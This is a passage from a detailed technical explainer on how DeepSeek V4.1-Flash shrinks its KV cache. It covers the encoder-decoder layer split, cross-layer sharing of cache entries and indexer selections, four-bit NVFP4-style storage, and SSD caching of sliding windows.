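| Sets of global KV for the upper half | one | one per layer | one |
| Sliding windows in the upper half | none | one per layer | one per layer |
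| Prompt tokens that enter the upper half | the last one | a tail of the prompt | the last 128 |

DeepSeek said it aimed to give the cache more capacity and to use more computation to produce the keys and values. If every decoder layer has its own matrices, each can extract different information from the same vectors, such as what a variable refers to in one layer and the grammatical role of the same word in another. The windows give the upper layers more up-to-date information about recent text, because the windows' keys and values come from each layer's own vectors rather than from the middle of the stack.

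CED's windows also have a drawback. They depend on what the decoder computed for earlier prompt tokens, so a service must either run a longer tail of the prompt through the decoder or accept an approximation. YOCO's upper layers don't have this dependency, so prefill can stop at the halfway point without changing the output.

The finished model's global KV is closer to YOCO's than the general formula implies. DeepSeek gave only one decoder layer its own projection, and the other decoder layers share the result. This sharing, a separate technique, is why the decoder's global KV is small.

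### Why the cache stays the same size

CED changes where keys and values come from, but not how many the model stores. With the formula above, 20 decoder layers would still produce 20 sets of entries, as many as if each layer had computed them from its own vectors.

Hayder Tirmazi of Boston University made this point in October and tested it. Tirmazi (2026), in *Context Compaction for World Models*, trained small models that predict the next room in a video game. An observer walks through a grid of randomly generated rooms, and when it returns to one, the model has to reproduce that room from its context. Each model has eight layers and 13 to 14 million parameters. Tirmazi built four versions, changing one property at a time on the way from an ordinary model to YOCO:

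| Model | Change from the row above | Growing cache, vectors per token | Prefill time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 16 | 14.53 ms |
| CED | upper keys and values come from the middle | 16 | 9.80 ms |
| CED with windows | lower half uses only sliding windows | 8 | 9.56 ms |
| YOCO | upper layers share one set of keys and values | 2 | 9.20 ms |

Switching from the ordinary model to CED cut prefill time by a third but left the cache at 16 vectors per token, a key and a value in each of eight layers. Later changes shrank the cache but saved little more time. Decoding was no faster with CED, at 5.89 ms per step compared with 5.74 ms without it, as expected since every layer still has to run.

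Tirmazi used the same models to test how smaller caches affect retrieval. The test replaced all but the last five steps of the context with steps from a different game world and measured how far accuracy fell. A large fall means that the model had been using the old rooms. For rooms last seen 32 to 63 steps earlier, CED did at least as well as the ordinary model. Restricting the lower half of the layers to windows made retrieval worse, and sharing one set of keys and values made it worse still.

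The difference became much larger when the models worked from rooms they had generated themselves. After a 128-step loop, the ordinary model and CED kept retrieval scores between 0.28 and 0.42, while both versions with a window-only lower half fell to 0.09 or less. Tirmazi doesn't know why. The result supports DeepSeek's decision to keep global attention in the encoder, but it comes from tiny models in a single game, and their CED decoders had no sliding windows.

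### More computation in the encoder or the decoder?

Leng and colleagues tested CED on text, with models of 90, 150 and 340 million parameters. Each has 12 layers, six in the encoder and six in the decoder, and every layer has a 128-token window. One encoder layer and one decoder layer make global KV, and the other layers with global attention reuse it. The saving again comes from this sharing, since the ordinary models in the comparison store keys and values in all 12 layers, six times as much.

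The score is bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. At 150 million parameters, CED scored 0.8716 and the ordinary model 0.8747, so taking the decoder's global KV from the middle of the stack did not visibly harm average prediction. CED was weaker at exact recall at the smaller sizes. When the second half of a text repeated the first word for word, CED scored 0.106 bits per byte worse than the ordinary model at 90 million parameters and 0.014 worse at 150 million. At 340 million, the differences between the models were small.

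The team also built a model in the style of YOCO, with no global attention in the lower half. On long documents, its lead over the ordinary model fell from 0.0094 bits per byte with 128 to 255 tokens of context to 0.0026 with 1,024 to 2,047 tokens. CED's lead stayed almost constant, at 0.0059 and 0.0063. The YOCO-style model also stored half as much global KV as CED, which could explain part of the difference, but the result agrees with Tirmazi's.

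The main experiment was about repetition. A model can compute more without adding parameters if it sends each token through the same layers several times. Leng and colleagues repeated four layers eight times, either in the encoder or in the decoder. These are the results at 150 million parameters:

| Model | Layer passes per prompt token | Layer passes per generated token | Global KV per token | Bits per byte |
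|---|---|---|---|---|
| CED | 6 | 12 | 8 KB | 0.8716 |
| CED, encoder layers repeated | 34 | 40 | 8 KB | 0.8468 |
| CED, decoder layers repeated | 6 | 40 | 8 KB | 0.8648 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 48 KB | 0.8747 |
| Ordinary, layers repeated | 40 | 40 | 48 KB | 0.8461 |

Repeating decoder layers took as much compute per generated token as repeating encoder layers but brought only 27% of the improvement. Leng and colleagues attribute this to the fixed global KV, which the decoder can read eight times but can't improve. Extra passes through the encoder refine the keys and values that the decoder later reads. CED thus saves compute on the prompt by fixing its stored keys and values early, and a more powerful decoder only partly makes up for the missing refinement.

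The type of layer being repeated also matters. In *Universal YOCO for Efficient Depth Scaling*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the window-only lower half of a YOCO model and raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 41.78 to 46.23 with the same training compute. In Leng and colleagues' tests, a model built this way improved almost as much on average as CED with a repeated encoder. But with more than 1,000 tokens of context, it lost 30% of the gain because the repeated layers couldn't attend to tokens outside their windows.

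Repeating encoder layers cancels the time savings from CED. When Leng and colleagues ran 18 of V4.1-Flash's encoder layers eight times on Nvidia GB200 chips, prefill took 5.1 times as long per token. This run measured only speed, because DeepSeek hadn't trained the model for repetition. The quality results cover only models with up to 340 million parameters and 2,048 tokens of context, far below the full-sized model's 552 billion parameters and million tokens. For that model, DeepSeek itself reports that CED performs about as well as the baseline.

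## How do 38 layers share four caches?

V4.1-Flash has 38 layers with global attention, but only four of them create global KV. Each of the other 34 reads the KV stored by one of those four. DeepSeek calls this method Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2). With it, the cache holds 2.5 entries per token of context. If each of the 38 layers kept its own entries at the same level of detail, the cache would hold 29 per token.

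### What one layer does for one token

Suppose the model is writing an answer and the newest token's vector has just reached a layer with global attention. If the layer borrows nothing, it first adds the new token to its main KV and indexer K. It then goes through four steps:

1. It computes a query for each of its 64 attention heads, and 32 smaller queries for its indexer.
2. The indexer compares its queries with the indexer key of every entry in the context, which gives one score per entry.
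3. The layer picks the 512 entries with the highest scores.
4. Each attention head attends to those 512 entries and to the 128 tokens in the layer's own sliding window, 640 entries in all.

Step 4 takes the same amount of work for a context of 10,000 tokens as for a million. The work in step 2 grows with every token, as does the store of entries and keys it uses. CSA2 reduces both by letting layers reuse what lower layers have already computed.

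### Full, Reindex and Reuse

DeepSeek gave each layer one of three fixed modes, which determine what it computes and what it borrows:

| | Full | Reindex | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main KV | computes | borrows | borrows |
| Indexer K | computes | borrows | borrows |
| Indexer queries | computes | computes | none |
| Selection of 512 entries | computes | computes | borrows |
| Attention queries | computes | computes | computes |
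| SWA KV | computes | computes | computes |

A layer in Full Mode does everything described above. The name is a little misleading, because "full attention" usually means attending to all entries, while this layer attends to only 512 selected ones.

A layer in Reindex Mode takes the main KV and indexer K from the nearest Full layer below it. It computes its own indexer queries, scores the shared keys again and makes a new selection. A layer in Reuse Mode takes the latest selection as well, so it goes straight to step 4.

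A Reuse layer has its own attention queries, window and experts, even though it borrows its selection of 512 entries from another layer. Given the same entries, one layer might put most of its weight on the line that defines a function, and the next on the comment above it. But a Reuse layer can't attend to an entry outside the borrowed selection, even if that entry would match its query well.

Three quarters of the model's layers use Reuse Mode, which also makes them quick to run. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, each of these layers needs only 11 kernels in decode and 15 in prefill. A kernel is a small program that the chip launches as a unit.

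### The arrangement of the 40 layers

Counting from one, the layers are arranged like this:

| Layers | Mode | Tokens per entry | Entries added per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | sliding window only | none | 0 |
| 3, 9 and 15 | Full | 2 | 1/2 each |
| 4–8, 10–14 and 16–20 | Reuse | 2 | 0 |
| 21 | Full | 1 | 1 |
| 25, 29, 33 and 37 | Reindex | 1 | 0 |
| the other 15 decoder layers | Reuse | 1 | 0 |

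The encoder thus has three groups of six layers, each with its own cache. The decoder has five groups of four, and all five read the cache that layer 21 makes from the encoder's output. The total is:

$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 = 2.5 \text{ entries per token}$$

Without sharing, the same layers would store 18 × 1/2 + 20 × 1 = 29 entries per token, 11.6 times as many.

Outside measurements agree with this count. *Twindex* (Xia, Fan et al., 2026), a study of serving models with very long contexts, reports that the main KV of V4.1-Flash takes 720 MiB for a million-token request. That is 720 bytes per token, or exactly 2.5 entries of 288 bytes each. The study also found indexer keys in only four layers.

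V4-Flash stored about 5.4 entries per token, so the number of entries has fallen by a factor of 2.2. The rest of the fourfold saving comes from smaller entries.

V4.1-Flash merges at most two tokens into each cache entry, compared with four or 128 in V4-Flash, and its decoder's entries don't merge tokens. Sharing caches across layers offsets the extra entries this finer detail requires. Without sharing, 38 layers would have to merge about 15 tokens into each entry to reach the same 2.5 entries per token.

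The decoder's cache accounts for one of the 2.5 entries, so merging its tokens in pairs would save only another half an entry. DeepSeek doesn't explain why the encoder has three caches and the decoder one, but the Causal Encoder-Decoder design may be the reason. A new encoder cache can include what the previous six layers computed. All global KV in the decoder comes from the output of layer 20, so a second decoder cache would only be another projection of the same vectors.

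Borrowing complicates training because DeepSeek spreads the layers over many machines, and a layer may be on a different machine from the layer it borrows from. DeepSeek puts a synchronized copy of the indexer, which it calls a shadow indexer, on each machine that needs one. The machines pass along the ordinary vectors together with the shared entries and selections, which they keep until the last borrowing layer has finished.

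### What CSA2 leaves out of CSA

CSA2 also has a simpler way for a layer to make its entries than V4's CSA. It removes the overlap between neighbouring entries and the learned signal that marked each token's position within the block. An encoder entry now draws on two tokens, and a decoder entry on one.

CSA2 also simplifies how the indexer keys are made. CSA made them from the tokens' vectors with a separate compression step, while CSA2 projects the finished main entry of 512 values down to a key of 128. According to DeepSeek, these changes simplify the implementation and make training more efficient.

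V4.1-Flash also has no HCA layers. Removing them saved little memory, but now no layer attends to its whole cache in a long context.

### Why share entries and selections separately?

Entries take up memory for as long as the context is in use, but a selection is a list of 512 positions that the model needs only while it processes one token. *IndexCache* describes the list as a temporary buffer that the next selection overwrites. A new selection therefore requires computation but adds nothing to the cache. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder has one set of entries and makes five selections from it.

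Changing the selection matters because a token's vector changes from layer to layer. Suppose the model is writing a call to a function. The query in layer 21 might match the function's definition, while the query in layer 33 might match the definition of an argument's type, which is in another file. With only one selection for the whole decoder, layer 33 could read the type's definition only if layer 21 had already selected it.

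Most selections don't change much from one layer to the next, though. In a 30-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, *IndexCache* found that adjacent layers had 70–100% of their selected tokens in common. The experiments then removed indexers and let the affected layers borrow selections. The scores are averages over five long-context benchmarks:

| Indexers kept | Evenly spaced, no retraining | Chosen by search, no retraining | Evenly spaced, trained for sharing |
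|---|---|---|---|
| all | 50.2 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| 1/2 | 47.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| 1/4 | 43.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| 1/8 | 35.3 | 46.1 | not tested |

How well a layer works with a borrowed selection depends mostly on training. A layer that has always used its own selection does badly with a borrowed one, but it can learn to use it. V4.1-Flash has eight indexers for 38 layers, slightly fewer than one in four, and DeepSeek trained it with sparse attention from the start. The results in the table are encouraging for that design, but every layer in *IndexCache* kept its own entries, so the experiment doesn't test sharing both selections and entries.

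Only so many layers can reuse the same selection. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that the *IndexCache* method breaks down when only one indexer in 16 remains in GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and when only one in 32 remains in DeepSeek-V3.2. These results come from single runs.

### Earlier ways of sharing across layers

Sharing cache entries between layers is an older technique than sharing selections. In *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention* (2024), Brandon, Mishra and colleagues let adjacent layers use the same keys and values. This halved a cache that multi-query attention had already reduced, at nearly the same accuracy. According to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), sharing one layer's entries among *c* layers shrinks the cache by about a factor of *c*.

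DeepSeek credits several later methods and names a shortcoming in each:

| Method | Layers share | DeepSeek's objection |
|---|---|---|
| *IndexCache* | selections | saves no main KV |
| YOIO | entries and one selection | a single selection limits performance |
| HySparse | entries and selections | some layers still use full attention |

The objection to *IndexCache* is plainly right, since every layer there stores its own entries. The other two are more open to dispute.

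YOIO (*You Only Index Once*; Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on YOCO, the design behind V4.1-Flash's split into encoder and decoder. In YOIO, the whole upper half of the model shares one cache and one selection of 2,048 tokens. The indexer's queries are computed from the middle of the stack, so the upper layers have no influence on which tokens it selects. A YOIO model with about four billion parameters averaged 49.3% over eight general benchmarks, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary model of the same size. On retrieval tests, it scored lower than the ordinary model at 16,000 tokens and higher at 32,000.

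These results don't show the loss that DeepSeek describes, and DeepSeek gives no measurements for its claim. But the two models work under different conditions. At 32,000 tokens, a selection of 2,048 covers 6% of the context. V4.1-Flash selects 512 entries from up to a million, or as little as 0.05%, which leaves much less room for entries that only some layers need.

*HySparse* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes an 80-billion-parameter model in which five of 49 layers use full attention. Each of the other 44 reuses both the cache entries and the selections of the nearest full-attention layer below it, which shrinks the cache almost tenfold. The model scored 62.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 32.6 on the harder MMLU-Pro. A version with full attention in every layer scored 61.8 and 33.8.

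DeepSeek objects to the five remaining full-attention layers because their work per token grows with the context. Xiaomi's follow-up, *HySparse2* (2026), defends them. Full attention computes exact weights for every token, so selecting tokens requires neither a separate indexer nor extra training to imitate attention. Xiaomi's developers also believe that full attention remains important for quality. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two designs.

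Gao and colleagues found that each borrowing layer needed its own sliding-window cache to preserve the model's abilities. They suggest that entries made for finding distant text may lack the local detail that a layer needs for the last few words. CSA2 also keeps a separate sliding-window cache (SWA KV) in each of its 40 layers.

More broadly, DeepSeek complains that none of these methods reduces all three factors in the size of a cache: bytes per entry, entries per token and layers with their own entries. CSA2 targets all three. A later paper on the trade-off, *LatentIndex* (October 2026), has groups of three layers share a compact form of the indexer keys, from which each layer makes its own selection.

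### The Hierarchical Sparse Indexer

Reindex layers save memory, but on their own they would save no scoring. At the maximum context of 1,048,576 tokens, layers 25, 29, 33 and 37 would each have to score more than a million keys for every token of the answer. DeepSeek avoids this by having layer 21 prepare a shortlist:

1. Layer 21 scores all 1,048,576 positions and picks the best 512 for its own attention.
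2. It divides the positions into 131,072 blocks of eight and gives each block the highest score of any position in it.
3. It keeps the best 2,048 blocks, which contain 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 positions.
4. The four Reindex layers score only these 16,384 candidates, and each picks its own 512.

Each Reindex layer then scores one key in 64. The shortlist always includes the 512 positions that layer 21 selected, which lie in at most 512 blocks. At least 1,536 of the shortlisted blocks therefore contain only positions that layer 21 didn't select, and later layers can select from these. In contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, the shortlist includes every position, so it has no effect.

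DeepSeek took the idea of filtering by block from *HISA*, whose method works without retraining. HISA averages the indexer keys in each block of 128 tokens, scores the averages and then examines the tokens in the best 64 blocks. It can miss a relevant token if the other 127 in the block are irrelevant, because they dilute the average. The V4.1-Flash method avoids this because layer 21 has already scored every position, so one high score is enough to keep a block. It also needs no stored averages. However, layer 21 has to scan the whole context, which HISA's filter would avoid.

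Filtering itself takes time. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a similar two-stage indexer that also uses block averages. Maintaining the averages, scoring them and gathering the candidates took so long that the method saved time overall only above 256,000 tokens.

The shortlist depends on layer 21's queries, so it may miss a passage that becomes relevant only in layer 33. DeepSeek added the restriction during post-training, the stage after the model has learned from its main body of text, and applied it just as in live use, so the later indexers could adapt to it. DeepSeek still lists selection errors as a possible weakness.

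### Why a million tokens cost only a quarter more computation

DeepSeek reports that the computation for one generated token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. This figure counts arithmetic operations weighted by precision, with a BF16 operation counting as 1, an FP8 operation as 0.5 and an FP4 operation as 0.25.

Only the index scans of the four Full layers keep growing with the context. At the maximum length, the three Full layers in the encoder score 524,288 keys each, and layer 21 scores 1,048,576. The Reindex layers add 4 × 16,384, for a total of about 2.7 million keys. V4-Flash merged more tokens into each entry but had 21 indexers, so it scored about 5.5 million.

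A rough estimate shows how small this is beside the fixed work. Each of the 16 billion active parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition. If these run in FP8, they count as 16 billion operations. Attention to 640 entries in each of 38 layers adds about 3.2 billion in BF16. One index score takes 32 heads × 128 values × 2 operations, and the indexer works in FP4:

$$2.69 \text{ million} \times 32 \times 128 \times 2 \times 0.25 \approx 5.5 \text{ billion}$$

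Adding 5.5 billion to a fixed 19.2 billion is an increase of 28% over a short context, close to DeepSeek's quarter. The same estimate gives the effect of each part of the design:

| Design | Keys scored per generated token, at 1,048,576 tokens | Estimated increase in computation from 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| An indexer in each of the 38 layers | 30.4 million | 320% |
| Eight indexers, no shortlist | 6.8 million | 72% |
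| Eight indexers with the shortlist | 2.7 million | 28% |

Borrowed selections therefore achieve most of the reduction, and the shortlist removes more than half of what remains.

During decoding, the chip must fetch every indexer key it scores as well as perform the operations, so the keys stay in fast memory even when a service moves the main entries elsewhere. Xia and colleagues tested a setup that kept the main entries in host memory, with only a small buffer of recently used ones in HBM. The indexer keys then took up 49% of each request's HBM at 256,000 tokens and 75% at a million.

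## How does the cache come to 890 bytes per token?

Together, the four layers that create global KV add an average of 2.5 entries to the cache for each token. In V4.1-Flash, an entry and its indexer key take up 356 bytes, so the cache averages 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token. The same pair took up 652 bytes in V4-Flash's CSA layers. Both models store 512 numbers in the main entry and 128 in the indexer key, but V4.1-Flash uses about four bits for each number in the main entry, while V4-Flash used eight bits for most of them and sixteen for the rest.

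### Four bits and a shared scale

Four bits allow only 16 patterns. DeepSeek uses a format named E2M1, which has one bit for the sign, two for an exponent *e* and one for a fraction *m*. The magnitude of the number is:

$$|x| = \begin{cases} m/2 & \text{if } e = 0 \\ 2^{\,e-1}\,(1 + m/2) & \text{if } e = 1, 2, 3 \end{cases}$$

This gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. With both signs there are 15 different values, because plus zero equals minus zero.

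Such a short list is of little use on its own, because if all the numbers in an entry were between −0.2 and 0.2, they would all round to zero. DeepSeek therefore splits the 512 numbers, which it calls channels, into 32 groups of 16 and stores one extra number, the scale, for each group. To write a group, the software divides its numbers by the scale and rounds each result to the nearest value on the list. To read the group, it multiplies the stored values by the scale. A common rule is to set the scale to the group's largest magnitude divided by 6, so that the largest magnitude becomes 6, the top of the list.

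Here are four numbers from a group of 16 whose largest magnitude is 1.5, which makes the scale 0.25:

| Original | Divided by 0.25 | Nearest E2M1 value | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| −0.65 | −2.6 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 0.33 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that one of the other 12 numbers in the group is 6. The scale rises to 1, and the same four numbers come back as 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third is now off by half its size. One large number makes the rounding coarser for its whole group, so small groups limit how many numbers lose precision. Here it affects 15 others, but it would affect 511 if the entire entry shared a single scale.

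Smaller groups need more scales, though. Each scale takes one byte, which adds half a bit per number in a group of 16 and brings the total to 4.5 bits.

### Two different four-bit formats

The indexer keys also use four bits per number, but in MXFP4, the format V4 already used for them. MXFP4 has the same 15 values and one scale for every 32 numbers. Its scale can only be a power of two, whereas the main KV's scale is in E4M3, an eight-bit format with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, which also allows seven values between one power of two and the next.

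The finer scale reduces the error. If a group's largest number is 1.75, the ideal scale is about 0.292. The nearest E4M3 value is 0.28125, which brings the number back as 1.6875, an error of about 0.06. The nearest powers of two are 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.25, the scaled number is larger than any value in the list, so it comes back as 1.5. At 0.5, it falls halfway between two values and comes back as 1.5 or 2. The error is 0.25 in each case.

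DeepSeek took the main KV's format from NVFP4, which the chipmaker Nvidia developed. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* puts NVFP4 at about 4.5 bits per value and MXFP4 at about 4.25. Both formats use the same list of values, so Nvidia could convert V4-Flash's expert weights from MXFP4 to NVFP4 by rewriting only the scales. For KV caches, Nvidia reports 5% higher accuracy with NVFP4 than with MXFP4 on the knowledge test MMLU, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Nvidia was testing its own format, but DeepSeek also found other four-bit formats more accurate than MXFP4.

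*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says the indexer still uses MXFP4 because the chip multiplies indexer queries and keys directly in four bits. This requires hardware that supports the format, and MXFP4 is an open industry standard that many kinds of chip can handle. The main entries don't have this constraint because the software converts them to a more precise format before attention uses them, and any chip can do that conversion. Four-bit storage therefore saves space in the main KV without making the attention arithmetic faster.

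### Why DeepSeek dropped the second scale

In addition to the group scales, NVFP4 has a single 32-bit scale for a whole table of values, which brings them into the range that the group scales can represent. DeepSeek left out this second scale because the cache's values are already within that range.

The largest E4M3 number is 448, and the largest E2M1 value is 6, so without a second scale the format reaches 448 × 6 = 2,688. The cache's values can't come close to that. Before the model stores an entry, it applies RMSNorm, which divides the 512 numbers by their root mean square and then multiplies each by a learned weight. In the finished model, the largest of these weights is about 1. The squares of the 512 numbers therefore add up to at most about 512, which limits every single number:

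$$\sum_{i=1}^{512} x_i^2 \lesssim 512 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |x_i| \lesssim \sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$$

A number could reach 22.6 only if the other 511 were all zero. The largest that DeepSeek observed in training was around 10.

Very small scales could also be a problem, since E4M3 loses precision below 1/64. But a group needs a scale that small only if its largest number is under about 0.09, in an entry whose typical number is around 1, so rounding the group a little more coarsely should hardly matter. DeepSeek found no measurable loss of accuracy from omitting the second scale. Omitting it saves almost no memory, because each table would have only one, but it simplifies the cache's layout.

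### Rounding after the positional rotation

Software can round an entry before or after RoPE, the rotation that marks the token's position.

Rounding entries before rotating them was slightly more accurate in DeepSeek's experiments, but the cache would then contain unrotated entries, which each layer would have to rotate on every read. For every generated token, 38 layers read up to 512 entries each, or up to 19,456 in total, while the model writes only 2.5 new ones. DeepSeek therefore rotates each entry once, rounds it and stores the result. The bound of 22.6 still applies, because rotating a pair of numbers doesn't change the sum of their squares.

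V4 kept the 64 positional numbers in BF16, at higher precision than the rest. V4.1-Flash stores all 512 numbers in the same four-bit format. This shrank the positional part from 128 bytes to 36, and the rest from 455 bytes, including scales, to 252. If DeepSeek had left the positional part in BF16, the cache would need 1,120 bytes per token.

### Training with the rounding

A model that has always worked with precise entries may depend on small differences that rounding removes. DeepSeek therefore used quantization-aware training, in which the model works with rounded numbers while it learns. In V4, the company applied this to the indexer and the expert weights. In V4.1-Flash, it extended the method to the main KV, starting in post-training.

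During training, the software rounds each entry as it would for storage, converts it back and passes it to attention. The rounding then affects the model's predictions, so training can adjust the parameters to make the rounding error less harmful.

Rounding interferes with training, which calculates how a tiny change in each number would change the model's error. A tiny change usually makes no difference once the number is rounded. In the example above, 0.33 and 0.34 both become 0.375. If training used this result directly, it would stop adjusting anything before the rounding step.

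The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. The software uses the rounded number to compute the prediction but ignores the rounding when it works backwards from the error. If a value slightly larger than 0.375 would reduce the error, training increases the original 0.33. The direction is only approximately right, but after enough increases the number rounds to the next value.

LMSYS describes the same procedure in Miles, software for training V4.1-Flash further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Miles generates the answers with SGLang, and its training code reproduces SGLang's rounding of main entries, indexer queries and indexer keys to four bits, and of the sliding-window cache to FP8. If only SGLang rounded the numbers, the answers would come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

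DeepSeek describes the loss from four-bit storage as marginal but has published no scores with and without it. It kept the SWA KV in FP8 because those entries proved sensitive to rounding. Storing them in four bits would have saved only about 1.5 MB per request.

### A reconstruction of the 890 bytes

DeepSeek publishes the total and the formats, but no breakdown. The following reconstruction uses the published dimensions:

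| Part of an entry | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Main KV, values | 512 × 4 bits | 256 |
| Main KV, scales | 512 / 16 × 1 byte | 32 |
| Indexer key, values | 128 × 4 bits | 64 |
| Indexer key, scales | 128 / 32 × 1 byte | 4 |
| Total | | 356 |

$$\left(3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1\right) \times 356 = 2.5 \times 356 = 890 \text{ bytes per token}$$

This reconstruction is very likely right, because it matches DeepSeek's figure exactly and similar assumptions give different totals. The total would be 850 bytes if the main KV also used MXFP4, 900 if the indexer keys had a scale for every 16 numbers, and 800 if all the scales were left out.

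Main KV takes up 720 of the 890 bytes, and indexer keys take up the other 170. The 720 figure agrees with the measurement by Xia and colleagues. By layer, the encoder's three caches take 178 bytes each and the decoder's single cache takes 356. Scales make up 90 of the 890 bytes, or about a tenth of the cache.

SGLang's documentation supports these formats. According to LMSYS, SGLang stores the shared main entries in FP4 and each layer's sliding window in FP8, and its indexer reads keys directly from an FP4 cache.

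vLLM seems to need more space. vLLM's guide quotes the 890 bytes and notes that DeepSeek trained the entries for FP4 storage. But its recommended settings for Nvidia's Blackwell chips select MXFP4 only for the indexer and FP8 for the KV cache. For a server with four H200 chips, the guide reports 38.5 GiB of cache space per chip, enough for about 20 million tokens. If each chip keeps a full copy of the cache, that is roughly 2,070 bytes per token, more than twice DeepSeek's figure.

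Storing the main entries in V4's format would explain much of the difference, since it would bring the global KV to 2.5 × 652 = 1,630 bytes per token. The sliding windows and the way vLLM divides memory into blocks may account for some of the rest, but the guide gives no breakdown. At 1,630 bytes, V4.1-Flash would need 46% as much global KV as V4-Flash, saving about half instead of three quarters, so an operator should measure the cache before planning around 890 bytes.

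### How much comes from sharing, and how much from four bits?

The fall from V4-Flash's 3,514 bytes to 890 combines three changes, and one of them makes the cache larger. V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens into each entry. The table applies the changes one at a time:

| Design | Entries per token | Bytes per token | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 5.4 | 3,514 | |
| V4.1-Flash's layers, each with its own entries | 29 | 18,908 | 5.4 times larger |
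| Four layers make the entries for all 38 | 2.5 | 1,630 | 11.6 times smaller |
| Main KV in four bits | 2.5 | 890 | 1.8 times smaller |

Sharing shrinks the cache by far the most, but the finer entries cancel most of that reduction. Overall, the new arrangement of layers shrinks the cache by a factor of 2.16, and four-bit storage shrinks it by a further factor of 1.83. Together they shrink it by a factor of 3.95, which DeepSeek reports as "roughly" fourfold. The order of these two steps hardly matters, since four-bit storage alone would have shrunk V4-Flash's cache by a factor of 1.84, to 1,914 bytes per token.

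The two contributions are of similar size, and neither alone would have cut the cache to a quarter of its earlier size. Four-bit storage shrinks the cache by less than half because the indexer keys were already in FP4. The main entry itself shrank by slightly more than half, from 584 bytes to 288.

### Cache size by context length

The 890 bytes cover only global KV. Each request also needs its fixed-size sliding windows, which take up about 3.2 MB in V4-Flash if their entries are 584 bytes each. DeepSeek hasn't published the size of V4.1-Flash's windows, but with the same entries they would come to:

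$$40 \text{ layers} \times 128 \times 584 \approx 3.0 \text{ MB}$$

*Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026), a study of keeping part of the cache in host memory, also counts a window in all 43 layers of V4. Its figure of 180 MB for 32 requests, or 5.6 MB each, assumes two bytes per number.

The windows barely shrank, so they weaken the saving in short contexts. These are estimates for one request, with global KV first and the windows second:

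| Context (tokens) | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4.1-Flash as a share of V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 14.4 + 3.2 = 17.6 MB | 3.6 + 3.0 = 6.6 MB | 38% |
| 100,000 | 351.4 + 3.2 = 354.6 MB | 89.0 + 3.0 = 92.0 MB | 26% |
| 1,048,576 | 3,685.0 + 3.2 = 3,688.2 MB | 933.2 + 3.0 = 936.2 MB | 25% |

The windows make up 45% of V4.1-Flash's cache at 4,096 tokens and 87% at 500 tokens. At 500 tokens, the model needs 69% as much cache as its predecessor. The one-quarter figure is accurate to within a percentage point at about 100,000 tokens and above, and the average input in DeepSeek's Ascend traffic is close to 100,000 tokens.

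The estimate for short contexts may be too unfavourable to V4.1-Flash, because it leaves out another fixed use of memory, the buffers for unmerged tokens. A layer that merges tokens has to keep the unmerged ones until a block is complete. *DeepSeek-V4* describes such a buffer, and vLLM reserves room for 128 tokens in each HCA layer. If every unmerged token needs 512 provisional values and 512 merging weights at two bytes each, the buffers in V4-Flash's 20 HCA layers take up another 5.2 MB. V4.1-Flash has at most one unmerged token in each of its three encoder caches. Including the buffers would lower its share at 4,096 tokens from 38% to about 29%, but would change the other two rows by less than half a percentage point.

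## How does SSD storage fall to one-eighth?

DeepSeek stopped storing the sliding-window (SWA) KV cache on its SSDs. For V4, that cache filled nearly half of the persistent store, and global KV filled the rest. Global KV is now a quarter of its former size, so the store needs about half of a quarter, or one-eighth, of the space it needed for V4.

The windows take up only about 3 MB per request in HBM. They took up much more room on SSDs because DeepSeek saved new copies of them at every turn of a conversation. V4.1-Flash doesn't need these copies because the service can rebuild missing windows with little computation, though only approximately.

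### What DeepSeek saved for V4

DeepSeek saved each conversation's global KV in full, so a cache hit covered the whole shared beginning except for a few tokens at the end that didn't fill a block.

By contrast, each layer needs SWA KV entries for only the 128 tokens just before the point where a text is continued. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the service saved a snapshot of these entries twice in every turn, at the end of the prompt so that a user could ask for a different answer to the same question, and at the end of the output so that the conversation could continue. At 584 bytes per entry, a snapshot of V4-Flash's 43 layers takes up about 3.2 MB.

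The service managed the two kinds of cache separately. When space ran short, it deleted the least recently used entries first. DeepSeek made the SSD store large enough that both kinds normally remained for more than 72 hours.

Saving snapshots was a compromise between three options that *DeepSeek-V4* describes:

- **Full SWA Caching** saves the window entries of every token. V4-Flash would need 43 × 584 bytes, or 25 KB, per token, about eight times as much as its compressed main entries. For a document of 100,000 tokens, the service would write 2.5 GB to disk and read back only 3.2 MB of it at each cache hit.
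- **Periodic Checkpointing** saves a snapshot every *p* tokens. After a hit, the service loads the last snapshot before the end of the shared text and recomputes the tokens after it. With *p* = 4,096, the snapshots would add 785 bytes per token, and the service would recompute about 2,000 tokens per hit on average.
- **Zero SWA Caching** saves no window entries and recomputes them all from the text and the stored global KV. This takes 128 tokens per layer, or 5,504 tokens for V4-Flash.

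Zero SWA Caching needs the least storage, but DeepSeek found that it required too much computation in production. The average request in the Ascend traffic described earlier had about 2,800 new tokens. Recomputing another 5,504 tokens would have tripled the prefill work.

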